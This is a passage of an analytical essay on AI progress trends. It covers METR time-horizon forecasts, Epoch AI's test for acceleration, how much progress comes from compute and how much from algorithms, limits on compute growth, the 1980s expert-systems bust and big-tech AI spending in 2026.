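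Their theorem concerns a product of $k$ logistic curves whose inflection points are evenly spaced, at $\alpha, 2\alpha, \ldots, k\alpha$, with a spacing of at least 2:

$$f(x) = \prod_{i=1}^{k} \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(x - i\alpha)}}$$

Up to time zero, before the first inflection point, $f$ grows like $e^{kx}$. After the last inflection point, it stays between a quarter of its ceiling and the ceiling itself. In between, it is roughly

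$$f(x) \approx \exp\left(-\frac{\alpha}{2}\left(k - \frac{x}{\alpha}\right)^2\right)$$

Taking the logarithm and differentiating gives a proportional growth rate of about $k - x/\alpha$. With five curves, this rate starts at 5 and falls by about 1 each time another curve passes its inflection point.

In the theorem, the growth rate can only fall, but in METR's data it rises, from a doubling every seven months to one every 3.6 months. The fitted model can accommodate this because the "1 +" in its formula lets reasoning contribute nothing at first and then add a new source of growth. The theorem describes a fixed set of technologies that are all growing from the start, so it can't be used to predict when another will arrive. Ge and colleagues say that prediction has to come from knowledge of the field.

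Their two-part model and METR's exponential gave similar forecasts until about July 2026, when the two-part model levelled off. Starting from one hour in March 2025, a seven-month doubling time gives about five hours by July 2026. Faster, Please!'s *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it* reports that METR put Claude Mythos Preview at roughly 16 hours in May, with a warning about noise. Both forecasts were too low, and the two-part model's was further off.

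The paper's main point about fragile forecasts still holds, because the seven-month forecast was too low by a factor of almost four by November 2026. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports the general point with another method, showing that four reasonable models fit METR's data about equally well but give very different forecasts.

Some independent evidence about the base curve comes from figures OpenAI published in November 2026 for how well its models predict text after pretraining alone. Zvi Mowshowitz points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 differed little, though they were almost three years apart. That fits a base curve that had flattened. But pretraining began to improve again with GPT-5.3, around the time Ge and colleagues published, and GPT-6.2 is far ahead of GPT-5.2. If the figures are right, the flattening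 was temporary, at least at OpenAI. They may be wrong, because OpenAI says it tested on little unseen text, and Toby Ord suspects that the shape of the graph is a measurement artifact.

### Epoch AI's test for acceleration

In April 2026, Epoch AI asked which curves best predict results they were not fitted to. It used four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), the logarithm of METR's time horizon, an index built from several mathematics benchmarks, and one built from WeirdML V2, a test in which models write machine-learning code with few attempts and no outside tools.

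Epoch computes the ECI by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark. Models tested on several benchmarks link the easy ones to the hard ones, so all models fit on one scale even if they weren't tested on the same benchmarks. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores about 130 and GPT-5 about 150. Naam cites a rule of thumb that five points correspond to one doubling of the time horizon at 80% success, so those 20 points would correspond to four doublings. By that rule, a straight line on the ECI corresponds to exponential growth in the time horizon, and an upward bend corresponds to faster than exponential growth.

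For each measure, Epoch AI fitted eight types of curve to the early data and compared their predictions with later results, mainly those of the next six months. It repeated this, adding one observation to the early data each time, until the data ran out. For METR's time horizon, the first round used data up to January 2024.

Progress accelerated on three of the four measures. The best predictor on all three was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest. Reasoning models started at a higher level and improved two to three times as fast. Several other accelerating curves also predicted individual measures well, so the test does not establish a precise growth rate.

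WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its scores best. This may be because its unusual restrictions differ from the conditions in which companies have been training their models, or because there is too little data, with only about a year of results from before reasoning models.

The list of candidates limits what the test could find:

| Type of curve | Changes of pace it allows in a rising trend |
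|---|---|
| Single straight line | None |
| Separate lines for reasoning models and others | Faster or slower |
| Straight line with at most one break | Faster or slower |
| Line with a logarithmic term, quadratic, power law, exponential, hyperbola | Faster only |

None of the eight candidate trends Epoch tested had a ceiling, and six could not have fitted a gradual slowdown any better than a straight line. Epoch chose suitable candidates for asking whether progress had accelerated, but the test cannot show that an inflection point is far away.

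The finding of acceleration doesn't depend on these restrictions, because the winning pair of lines could have shown a slowdown but showed an acceleration. Hindsight is a subtler problem. Epoch hid the later results from each curve, but the researchers already knew that reasoning models had been important when they gave them a separate line, which a forecaster in early 2024 would not have known to do. Two straight lines also cannot show whether the pace of progress among reasoning models has begun to change.

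### Gary Marcus's objections

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of optimistic claims about AI, objects that METR's headline figure requires only 50% success and covers only software tasks.

The first objection is a fair warning against reading a 12-hour time horizon as the ability to do 12-hour jobs, because a worker who fails half the time is not much use for many jobs. But the choice of success rate need not affect the trend. If the time horizon at 80% success were always a fifth of the one at 50%, both would double at the same speed. METR says the two trends are very similar and expects the same at higher success rates, though it has too few suitable tasks to measure a 99% time horizon.

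The two measures diverged for a while in 2025. Between GPT-5 in August and Claude Opus 4.5 in November, the time horizon at 50% success more than doubled, while at 80% it rose only from 25 minutes to 27. Marcus's objection looked strong then. But according to Naam, Claude Mythos Preview had reached 4 hours at 80% by early 2026, nine times the figure for Opus 4.5.

The figures at 80% also deserve less trust. METR's formula has only two adjustable numbers, so it cannot fit easy and hard tasks separately. METR (2026) explains that getting better at very hard tasks can lower a model's time horizon at 80%, because its fitted curve becomes flatter. According to the subtitle of *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories*, the figures at 80% are wrong by an order of magnitude.

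The 50% success rate that defines a time horizon is an average across tasks, and the rate on individual tasks can be very different. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. METR found that on tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, the model always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third, and had mixed results on the rest. Such a model is more useful than its average suggests to someone who knows which tasks it always completes.

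The objection about software is harder to answer. METR replies that it found similar exponential trends in other domains, though at very different levels. *Against the METR graph*, an article in Transformer, argues that METR's tasks are unrealistic. Transformer also published a response to the findings from other domains, which says those tests share many of METR's faults: many of the human completion times are guesses, the tasks are also unrealistic, and AI companies train hard for all of them. If so, the similar trends support METR's result less than they seem to.

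Epoch AI also notes that the three measures that accelerated in its analysis mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer. It says such tasks suit reinforcement learning, so progress on them may have sped up more than progress on other work.

Evidence from real jobs supports Marcus's claim that time horizons overstate what AI can do outside tidy software tasks. Naam calculates that AI systems succeed 80% of the time on research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, far below what METR's trend would suggest. But AI is also getting better at real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks of two to four hours rose from 23% in March 2026 to 46% in October. The overstatement does not show that progress outside tidy software tasks is slow, and nobody yet has a long enough trend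 to say how fast it is.

### Why the pace does not reveal its cause

The fitted trends for work with checkable answers count against the view that breakthroughs are slowing, which predicts that progress should be slowing already. They don't show whether AI research is still in its early stage or is being accelerated by funding, because they plot ability over time and leave out research effort.

METR's trend sped up from 1.7 doublings a year in the March 2025 estimate to 3.3 in the November 2026 estimate. The graph would look the same under the early-stage and funding-driven readings, because it doesn't show how much research effort went into each doubling. If effort also roughly doubled between the two periods, each unit of effort produced about as many doublings as before, as the early-stage reading predicts. If effort quadrupled, each unit produced about half as many, as the funding-driven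 reading predicts.

Dividing the models into reasoning models and others does not isolate a cause either. Epoch AI notes that, within a few months of each other, companies began using more reinforcement learning, models began writing out long chains of reasoning, and developers began using more computing power for each answer. All three changes cost money, and the first two were also partly new ideas.

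Researchers disagree about what caused the recent speed-up in Anthropic's internal capability index. Naam reports that METR attributes most of it to AI-assisted research, while the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of it.

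## How much of the progress was bought with computing power

On central estimates, more computing power accounts for about 40–60% of recent growth in what developers get out of training, and better methods account for the rest. This split probably understates the role of computing power, because researchers need it to find better methods, and the most valuable method they have found saves more of it as training runs get larger.

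### Effective compute

To compare the two contributions, researchers put them in the same unit. *Effective compute* is training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency:

$$\text{effective compute} = A \times C$$

Here $C$ is training compute, and $A$ is how many times as much compute an older reference method would need to reach the same capability. If a new method reaches a given score with a third of the compute, $A$ triples.

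According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, updated on 5 November 2026, training compute for leading language models has grown fivefold a year since 2020. The growth of $A$ is much less certain. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) examined more than 200 test results from 2012 to 2023 and found that the computing power needed for a fixed level of performance halved every eight to nine months, so efficiency grew almost threefold a year. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, Anson Ho reviews the later estimates and gives a best guess of tenfold a year, with an 80% range of twofold to fiftyfold. This estimate includes gains from training after pretraining.

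Effective compute is training compute multiplied by efficiency, so we use logarithms to find each factor's share of the growth. If training compute grows fivefold and efficiency threefold, effective compute grows fifteenfold, and computing power's share is $\ln 5 / \ln 15$, or 59%.

| Yearly growth in efficiency | Yearly growth in effective compute | Share from more computing power |
|---|---|---|
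| 2 times (low end of Ho's range) | 10 times | 70% |
| 3 times (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues) | 15 times | 59% |
| 10 times (Ho's best guess) | 50 times | 41% |
| 50 times (high end of Ho's range) | 250 times | 29% |

Better chips also contribute. According to Epoch AI, training costs rise 3.5-fold a year, and a dollar spent on AI chips buys 49% more performance each year. Extra spending therefore accounts for about three quarters of the growth in training compute, and for 31–45% of the growth in effective compute on the two central estimates.

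The range for efficiency is so wide partly because there are few models to compare. One method is to find models with similar scores and measure how quickly the computing power used to train them falls. GPT-5 came out about a month after Grok 4 and performed similarly with roughly a fifth of the training compute. If that rate continued for a year, efficiency would improve by a factor of $5^{12}$, or about 244 million. The alternative is to fit a statistical model to all the data, but this often involves assuming that every company has equally good methods at any given time. Epoch AI reports that this assumption could make the estimated growth rate up to nine times too high.

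In Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025), Ryan Greenblatt attributed slightly more of the progress to better methods than to computing power. He guessed that methods were becoming 4.5 times as efficient each year while training compute grew 3.5-fold, which puts the share from computing power at 45%. He also thought that a new model trained with the latest methods but only as much computing power as GPT-4 would not be much worse than o3, then one of the best models.

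### Research needs computing power too

All these splits treat $A$ and $C$ as separate, but a company with more chips can also test more ideas. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying that many ideas look good in small models and fail in large ones. Companies therefore have to run large experiments to find out which ideas work.

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, built a model in which computing power pays for progress twice, once through training and once through research. It starts by making METR's time horizon, $Y$, depend on effective compute:

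$$Y = F(AC)$$

Methods then improve at a rate that depends on $E$, the computing power used for experiments:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}$$

The exponent $\lambda$ sets how much running more experiments speeds up research, and $\beta$ sets how quickly ideas get harder to find as methods improve. The equation has no term for researchers, human or AI. This is the model's strongest assumption, and it rules out a "software-only singularity", in which AI systems improve AI methods faster and faster without more chips.

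Dividing both sides by $A$ shows that the growth rate of $A$ is proportional to $E^{\lambda}/A^{\beta}$. If $E$ grows steadily, the growth rate of $A$ settles where the top and bottom of that fraction grow equally fast. Writing $g$ for a growth rate, this means

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E$$

Let $\gamma$ be the percentage rise in the time horizon from 1% more effective compute. The time horizon then grows at the rate $\gamma(g_C + g_A)$. If training and experiments each keep a fixed share of a company's research compute, both grow at the same rate as the total, $g$, and

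$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g$$

As long as $\gamma$ is constant, halving the growth rate of computing power also halves that of the time horizon. These are continuous growth rates, so half of fourfold annual growth is twofold annual growth. Whitfill and colleagues estimate $\gamma$ at about 0.45 and cite an earlier estimate of about 0.95 for $\lambda/\beta$ at OpenAI. With those values, fourfold annual growth in computing power raises the time horizon 3.4-fold a year, close to the 3.3-fold annual growth that METR found for 2019 to early 2025.

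Whitfill and colleagues checked whether $\gamma$ is constant using two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within a family share the same methods but differ in training compute. A single slope for both families explained 91% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon within each group of results, and 95% after an adjustment for models trained with an inefficient mix of size and data. The line flattened slightly for the largest models. The researchers do not consider evidence from two families decisive.

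The forecast uses OpenAI's spending projections, under which growth in computing power slows from about 2028. A one-month time horizon at 50% success then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. At 80% success, it arrives seven years later than if the trend continued. Harder milestones are delayed more because more of the growth needed to reach them happens during the slow period. If the flattening in the test data is real, the delays are longer, and even a one-week time horizon arrives seven years late instead of two. Adding human researchers to the model changes little, since halving the growth of computing power then slows the growth of the time horizon by about 45% instead of 50%.

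Data from 2019 to 2025 cannot establish that growth in computing power caused growth in the time horizon, because any two exponential trends are proportional. Later results fit the model badly. The time horizon most recently grew tenfold in a year, which under this model would take almost fourteenfold growth in computing power. OpenAI's computing power grew only about fourfold in each of 2024 and 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026), so something besides the total amount of computing power must have changed.

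The forecast dates are therefore doubtful, even if slower growth in computing power would still slow progress. If the 3.6-month doubling time held, the time horizon would pass one working month, about 167 hours, in autumn 2027, before the projected slowdown begins.

### Savings that grow with scale

Computing power may also explain much of the progress usually credited to ideas. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) tried to account for an earlier estimate that language models became 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023. They took a small modern model, swapped out one improvement at a time and measured how much more computing power it needed to do equally well.

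Most of the improvements raised efficiency by less than a factor of two. Together they made the modern model 7.9 times as efficient as the older design it replaced, although multiplying their separate gains would give 21.7. Even including other studies' estimates for improvements not tested here, the total gain at this small scale was less than 100-fold.

Two changes saved more computing power in larger training runs. One was the move from the LSTM, a design that reads text one piece at a time, to the transformer, a 2017 Google design that processes whole passages at once. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power as the transformer to reach an easy target, and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The other change, known as "Chinchilla" after the model that demonstrated it, came in 2022, when DeepMind researchers found that developers had been making models too large for the amount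 of text they trained on.

The transformer's advantage grows because its errors fall faster as computing power increases. Suppose the reducible part of the error falls as $C^{-a}$ for the LSTM and as $C^{-b}$ for the transformer, with $b$ larger than $a$. To match an LSTM trained with $C$ operations, a transformer needs a number proportional to $C^{a/b}$, so the saving is

$$\frac{C}{C^{a/b}} = C^{\,1 - a/b}$$

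times a constant. If $a/b$ were 0.8, for example, using 100,000 times as much computing power would make the saving ten times larger, without any new idea.

Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated their results to a typical notable model of 2023:

| Source of savings | Efficiency gain at 2023 scale |
|---|---|
| LSTM to transformer | 352 times |
| Chinchilla correction | 3.7 times |
| Improvements that save the same at any scale | 2.6 times |
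| Total | about 3,360 times |

On a logarithmic scale, the two changes that depend on scale make up 88% of the total. Efficiency would appear to rise every year if each year's best models were compared with an LSTM, but much of that rise could come from companies using one 2017 idea in ever larger training runs rather than from a steady stream of new ideas.

The measured rate of progress depends on which type of model is used as the baseline. Gundlach and colleagues consider a series of ever larger "mixture of experts" models, which use only part of their network for each piece of text. The models' efficiency grows by 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but doesn't grow relative to ordinary transformers, because they are always twice as efficient as those.

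If this account is right, it favours the funding-driven reading, because part of what looks like steady yearly invention would stop when training runs stopped growing. But the account relies on a long extrapolation. Epoch AI notes that the LSTM experiments used fewer than $10^{17}$ operations, about five orders of magnitude below the scale to which the conclusion applies. The account also leaves a 6.5-fold gap to the earlier estimate, and it covers only the years to 2023, before reasoning models.

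There is also evidence that models improve without more training compute. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b took about as much compute to train as GPT-3 but does far better on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Ho calculates that this pair implies efficiency gains of two- to fivefold a year. Developers can train a small model on a larger model's outputs, a technique called *distillation*, and such comparisons usually leave out the larger model's compute. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the larger model's abilities with 3% of its training compute.

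Better data may matter more than better model designs. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly data*, trained small models on combinations of public training recipes and text collections from 2019 to 2025. At $10^{19}$ operations, newer data made training 12 times as efficient, and newer recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. Together, they improved efficiency by only about 15-fold over six years, or 1.57-fold a year. Patel and Han think the newer recipes' main contribution may have been to make very large training runs possible, since older recipes can break down at scale. A test with small models would not measure that contribution, which is useful only to companies that can afford large runs.

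### The one-time boost from reinforcement learning

Computing power could also explain the acceleration since 2024, even though the total did not grow any faster. Companies devoted a rapidly growing share of it to reinforcement learning. Because that share started out tiny, they could multiply it many times at little extra cost.

Suppose pretraining costs 1 unit and reinforcement learning starts at 0.01:

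| Reinforcement learning | Total training compute | Increase in total for the last tenfold step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.01 | – |
| 0.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| 1 | 2 | 82% |
| 10 | 11 | 450% |

The first tenfold increases in reinforcement learning compute add almost nothing to total training compute. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. From then on, reinforcement learning compute can grow only about as fast as total training compute.

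Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale?* noted in 2025 that OpenAI's o3 used ten times as much computing power for reinforcement learning as o1, released four months earlier. It argued that if increases like that continued, the computing power used for reinforcement learning would catch up with total training compute within about a year, probably by 2026. Growth would then slow to about fourfold a year, and progress in reasoning models might slow too. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had described the same situation in January 2025 as a "crossover point" at which a powerful new method was still early on its curve.

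Toby Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?*, from October 2025, was more pessimistic. It used OpenAI's charts of scores on a mathematics competition, where raising a score from 20% to 80% took about 100 times as much computing power for answering questions, or about 10,000 times as much for reinforcement learning. Ord estimated that an improvement as large as the one from GPT-3 to GPT-4 would take a millionfold increase in computing power for reinforcement learning. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4, released in July 2025, already used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining. Ord expected perhaps one more tenfold increase beyond GPT-5 and then "the end of the line for cheap RL-scaling".

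The slowdown is not visible in the main trends, although the arithmetic behind it is sound, since no part of a budget can outgrow the whole forever. Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared, compared with 6 points a year for other models. METR estimated in November 2026 that the time horizon was still doubling every 3.6 months.

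The picture is less clear for individual models. The rise from 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 to 27 hours in November equals one doubling in almost eight months. METR used new and harder tasks in November, so the two numbers are not strictly comparable, but they are consistent with a slowdown that began during 2026.

If progress has continued at the same pace, there are two likely explanations. Leading companies may have had more room to expand reinforcement learning than Ord thought. Greenblatt estimated in May 2025 that OpenAI could use about 30 times as much reinforcement learning as it had for o3, provided it could build enough training tasks. Alternatively, other improvements may have replaced reinforcement learning as the main source of progress. OpenAI's figures show pretraining improving again from GPT-5.3 onwards, which would also contradict Ord's suggestion that companies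 might have lost the ability to turn more computing power into more intelligence. Epoch AI had acknowledged from the start that better data or algorithms might be behind most of the progress in reasoning.

### Paying for longer answers

Reasoning models also need more computing power to answer each question. A company pays to train a model once and can spread that cost over all its users, but it pays for each long answer separately. If longer answers produced most of the recent gains, what customers are willing to pay could limit progress.

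To separate the effect of longer answers from other improvements, Ord's *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* compared Claude Sonnet 3.7, a reasoning model, with the earlier model that Ord assumes Anthropic built it from. Ord estimated how well the reasoning model would do if its answers were only as long as the earlier model's, and attributed the rest of the improvement to length.

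| Benchmark | Gain at equal length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH level 5 | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond (science) | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| OTIS Mock AIME (mathematics) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

On MATH level 5, the reasoning model's answers were up to 30 times as long as the non-reasoning model's. This comparison covers one pair of models from one company, and only the first step to reasoning, not the later generations.

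In *Are the Costs of AI Agents Also Rising Exponentially?*, Ord used a chart that METR published with its GPT-5 results to calculate hourly costs for AI models, dividing the cost of an AI attempt by the hours a human would need for the same task. Human software engineers cost about $120 an hour, while GPT-5 cost about $13 an hour on 45-minute tasks and $120 an hour on two-hour tasks. At the limit of its ability, on 90-minute tasks, o3 cost $350 an hour. Models with longer time horizons tended to have higher hourly costs, which Ord calls moderate evidence that hourly costs are rising exponentially. The chart covers few models, and METR's prices for the OpenAI models were estimates that may have been too high.

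Greenblatt replied in Redwood Research's *Distinguish between inference scaling and "larger tasks use more compute"* that a model that completes tasks twice as long will naturally use about twice as much computing power, just as a person needs twice as many hours. Its cost relative to a human stays the same, so this kind of growth can continue. Gains are unsustainable only if they come from spending a growing fraction of what a human would cost. Greenblatt suspected that most of the gains in 2025 were sustainable, but illustrated the argument with invented data.

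Ord and Greenblatt disagree less than they seem to, because Ord's hourly cost already adjusts for task length. If the time horizon doubles and the cost per task doubles, the hourly cost is unchanged and Greenblatt is right. If the cost per task quadruples instead, the hourly cost doubles, and a few more such increases make the AI more expensive than a person. They disagree about which of these has been happening.

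Results since then rule out the simplest version of the worry, that companies are just running similar models for longer. The time horizon rose about twelvefold between GPT-5 in August 2025 and the best public models of November 2026. Ord sets each model's limit at the point where 10% more spending extends its time horizon by only 1%. At that rate, getting the same gain by running GPT-5 for longer would have required $12^{10}$, or about 60 billion, times the spending, so the models themselves must have improved.

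But that does not settle the dispute in Greenblatt's favour. Ord argues that training teaches models to make good use of much longer answers, and such models could have both a longer time horizon and a higher hourly cost. Ord has some evidence that hourly costs are rising, but it covers only a few models from 2025 and ends with the GPT-5 generation. Greenblatt's view is a plausible judgment, but it has no cost data behind it.

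### How long computing power can keep growing

Leading AI companies have been increasing their computing power faster than the supply of AI chips has grown, by taking a larger share of that supply. Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that OpenAI's computing power was growing about fourfold a year, compared with threefold for the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's working AI chips at the end of 2025. If they started at 20% and their computing power grew fourfold a year while the world's total grew threefold, their share would reach about 80% within five years.

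AI companies may run out of room to expand their computing power sooner. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter was growing 2.5-fold a year by November 2026, down from about sixfold in 2023. If the world's total AI computing power grew at that rate, two companies that started with a combined 20% share and grew their computing power fourfold a year would need every AI chip in the world by about mid-2029.

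After that, their growth would depend on how fast the whole industry could expand, and money would become a serious limit. Spending on AI chips and data centres was approaching $1 trillion a year in 2026, almost 1% of world output. The computing power a dollar buys grows by about 49% a year, so quadrupling computing power every year would take about 2.7 times as much money each year. Spending of $1 trillion in 2027 would have to rise to more than $7 trillion in 2029. Epoch AI thinks this is feasible only if AI dramatically speeds up economic growth.

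Chip factories are another constraint. In May 2025, Redwood Research published Greenblatt's rough estimate that AI chips used 15% of the relevant factory capacity. Using all of that capacity for AI would allow fewer than three doublings of AI chip production, and further growth would require new factories. Greenblatt expected the growth of computing power to slow around 2029 because of limits on either factory capacity or investment.

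Companies are also nearing the limit on how long training runs can usefully last. The length of the largest runs has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, and longer runs have accounted for about a third of the growth in training compute since 2018. Epoch AI expects the largest runs to reach about nine months around 2027. Beyond that length, companies would do better economically to wait and start with better chips and methods. If runs stopped getting longer, growth in training compute would slow from fivefold a year to about 3.6-fold unless companies used more chips at once.

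Electricity and construction look less restrictive for now. OpenAI tripled the power capacity of its data centres in both 2024 and 2025, reaching 1.9 gigawatts, and expects to have more than 10 gigawatts in 2027. Builders can finish a gigawatt-scale data centre in about two years. On its trends page, Epoch AI still projects that training compute will keep growing through 2030, which is more optimistic than its May analysis of chip supply.

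None of these limits would stop progress, because better chips would add computing power even if spending were flat. The model by Whitfill and colleagues gives a rough estimate of the slowdown. If the growth of computing power fell from fourfold to 2.5-fold a year, a doubling time of 3.6 months would lengthen to 5.4 months. If it fell to 1.49-fold, the improvement from chips alone, the doubling time would be about a year. Greenblatt expects slower growth in computing power to take perhaps two or three years to affect AI progress, so if that growth slowed in 2029, the effect might not be visible in test scores until 2031 or 2032.

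## What happened when AI funding collapsed before, and how today's boom compares

Investors could pull out of AI long before chips or electricity run short. They pulled out in the late 1980s, when the market for expert systems, then the leading AI products, collapsed. Research funding also shrank, but researchers kept finding new methods. Today's boom has far more revenue behind it, but spending is still well above that revenue, so another collapse is possible.

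Funding is *inflated* when it depends on expected returns that current revenue does not support, whether or not the research works. A technology can improve every year while its backers lose money, perhaps because competition pushes prices down or because customers arrive after the loans come due.

Wachter and Wachter, in *What Investment Data Implies about the AI Transition*, estimate how much technology companies are betting on future returns. The five largest US technology firms put $380 billion into buildings and equipment in 2025, and forecasters expected about twice that in 2026. The firms risk bankruptcy unless their expected profits grow to match. In the economists' model, investment on this scale makes sense if companies are preparing for a boom that would make the AI sector about 2.7 times as productive. That figure measures the size of the bet and doesn't predict whether it will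 pay off.

### The expert-systems boom

The first large cuts to AI research came in the 1970s. The ALPAC report to the US government had judged machine translation a failure in 1966, and in 1973 the mathematician James Lighthill wrote a damning survey of AI for Britain's Science Research Council. *Implications for AI Research* (Senator, 2026) dates the first "AI winter" from the mid-1970s to 1980. *Growing Signs of AI Development Slowdown* (Sparks, 2024) recounts that by 1984 AI was attracting heavy funding again, and the researchers Roger Schank and Marvin Minsky warned a conference that hype would bring a second winter.

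The new money went to expert systems. These programs stored specialists' knowledge as if-then rules, and a separate inference engine chained the rules together to reach a conclusion. One, R1, worked out which components went into each minicomputer that the Digital Equipment Corporation sold. Others diagnosed diseases or looked for metal deposits. Japan's Fifth Generation project and the US Strategic Computing Initiative paid for research, and companies were investing about $1 billion a year by 1985.

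Several firms sold "shells", which were inference engines without any rules. But the main cost of an expert system was turning experts' knowledge into rules, and the buyer of a shell still had to pay for that. Other firms, such as Symbolics, sold computers designed to run Lisp, the usual language of AI research. General-purpose workstations from Sun and Apollo had many more customers, and they soon overtook the specialised machines at a much lower price.

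The programs themselves had deeper problems. They gave unreliable answers to cases near the edge of their rules, they couldn't learn, and people had to keep updating them as the world changed. Even a program that worked could be of little use. For example, automating diagnosis saved doctors little time because it is a small part of their job.

After the crash, funders tended to prefer specific applications, such as image understanding or planning, over general approaches to AI. Researchers moved to case-based reasoning, which solves a new problem by adapting the solution to an old one, and to statistical learning, in which programs extract knowledge from data. Some avoided the term "AI" in their proposals.

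Users gave up expert systems more slowly than researchers did. Senator counted words in conference paper titles and found that "expert system" had vanished from those at AAAI, the main American AI conference, by the 1990s. At its sister conference for working applications, 6 of 30 titles contained the word "expert" in 1989, and 4 of 18 still did in 1996. Rule-based processing also became an ordinary feature of database software. The collapse therefore ended expert systems as a research fashion and an industry, but people kept using the technique.

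### How Senator compares the two booms

Senator sees the same rush towards one technique today. At AAAI, the number of papers with "large language model" or "LLM" in the title rose from 1 in 2022 to 264 in 2025. In 1980, 8 papers had "expert" in the title. The conference is much larger now, so the counts exaggerate the difference. Corporate investment in AI exceeded $252 billion in 2024, compared with $1 billion in 1985 (roughly $3 billion in 2024 prices).

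Both booms also needed specialised hardware. Small firms made Lisp machines in small numbers, mostly for research laboratories. Today's AI chips come from some of the richest companies and work alongside other computing equipment, so a cheaper general-purpose machine is less likely to replace them. Language models also learn from text, which removes the knowledge-gathering bottleneck that made expert systems so expensive, although what they learn can be wrong and is hard to inspect.

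Senator describes three ways a boom can end. In *disillusionment*, the technology fails to meet inflated expectations and funding disappears, as happened with expert systems. In *realism*, the boom deflates slowly while people learn what the technology is good for. In *explosion*, the technology meets or exceeds expectations and transforms the world, as the internet eventually did. Senator hopes for realism and thinks it is the most likely outcome.

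The comparison is useful as a list of ways to fail but weak as a forecast, because it relies mainly on one earlier boom. Senator also wrote shortly after the release of GPT-5 in 2025, before the large gains of 2026. Sparks argued more specifically in November 2024 that AI companies had to improve neural networks fundamentally or face a third winter, but progress on programming and mathematics tests sped up instead.

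*The tension between AI and productivity*, a working paper on the cost of AI, attributes earlier AI winters to a lack of technical progress and warns that investment might now dry up because returns do not justify the costs. The contrast is too sharp, because cost was also part of why expert systems failed. But the paper is right that AI could keep improving and still lose its funding.

### Can a crash leave something useful behind?

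The economist Carlota Perez gives a more hopeful account of crashes in *Technological Revolutions and Financial Capital* (2002). She divides the life of a major technology into two periods. During *installation*, speculators pour in money and build more than customers need. When the bubble bursts, the canals, railways or cables remain. During *deployment*, businesses throughout the economy use them, and most of the benefits arrive. On this view, wasteful investment pays for infrastructure that more careful investors would have built slowly or not at all.

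One criticism is that the theory is based on only five technological revolutions. It is also hard to test because it is flexible about dates. For example, Perez later treated the dotcom crash of 2000 and the financial crisis of 2008 as two parts of the same turning point.

AI hardware also fits the account poorly. Railway track lasts for decades, but AI chips lose value quickly because newer ones are so much better. At the current rate of improvement, a dollar will buy about seven times as much computing power in five years. Buildings and power connections would keep their value longer.

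Falling chip prices could still help AI recover. Leicht (2024), in *Future AI Progress Might Not Be Linear*, argues that computing power would keep getting cheaper while AI stagnated, so progress could be explosive once investment returned. That assumption was safer in 2024 than it is today, because spending on AI now funds much of the chip industry's development work and a crash could slow the improvement of chips too. Nvidia's yearly profit has grown from just over $4 billion in 2019 to more than $120 billion, according to The Week's *The AI bubble*.

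### Spending and revenue in 2026

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta spent more than $210 billion on buildings and equipment in the third quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier, according to *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026). Together they plan to spend $720–740 billion over the whole year. Some of this spending is not for AI, but AI accounts for most of the growth.

The table combines Fitzgerald's figures for planned spending with company results from *五家科技巨头财报出炉，三家自由现金流为负* (王, 2026), a Chinese business news report. Free cash flow is the cash a business generates minus its capital spending.

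| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Free cash flow, third quarter | Growth in cloud revenue over a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | −$33.5 billion | 39% |
| Alphabet | $195–205 billion | −$9.1 billion | 103% |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | +$18.6 billion | 48% |
| Meta | $135–145 billion | −$2.1 billion | – |

These companies used to pay for AI out of their own earnings. In the first nine months of 2026, those four and Oracle together spent $556.9 billion and generated $542.9 billion, the first shortfall since 2011, according to a Reuters analysis in Financial Express' *Nasdaq faces $2 trillion wipeout*. They can cover the gap from savings for a while, but the boom increasingly depends on lenders and shareholders (Phillips, 2026, *Meta joins Big Tech's negative free cash flow club*).

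Anthropic's accounts became public when it prepared to sell shares. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* that the company's revenue was $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026, up from $1.4 billion a year earlier. It made an operating loss of $567 million, after an operating profit of $974 million in the previous quarter. Its net loss was $23.3 billion, mostly from an accounting charge for the rising value of notes that holders can convert into shares.

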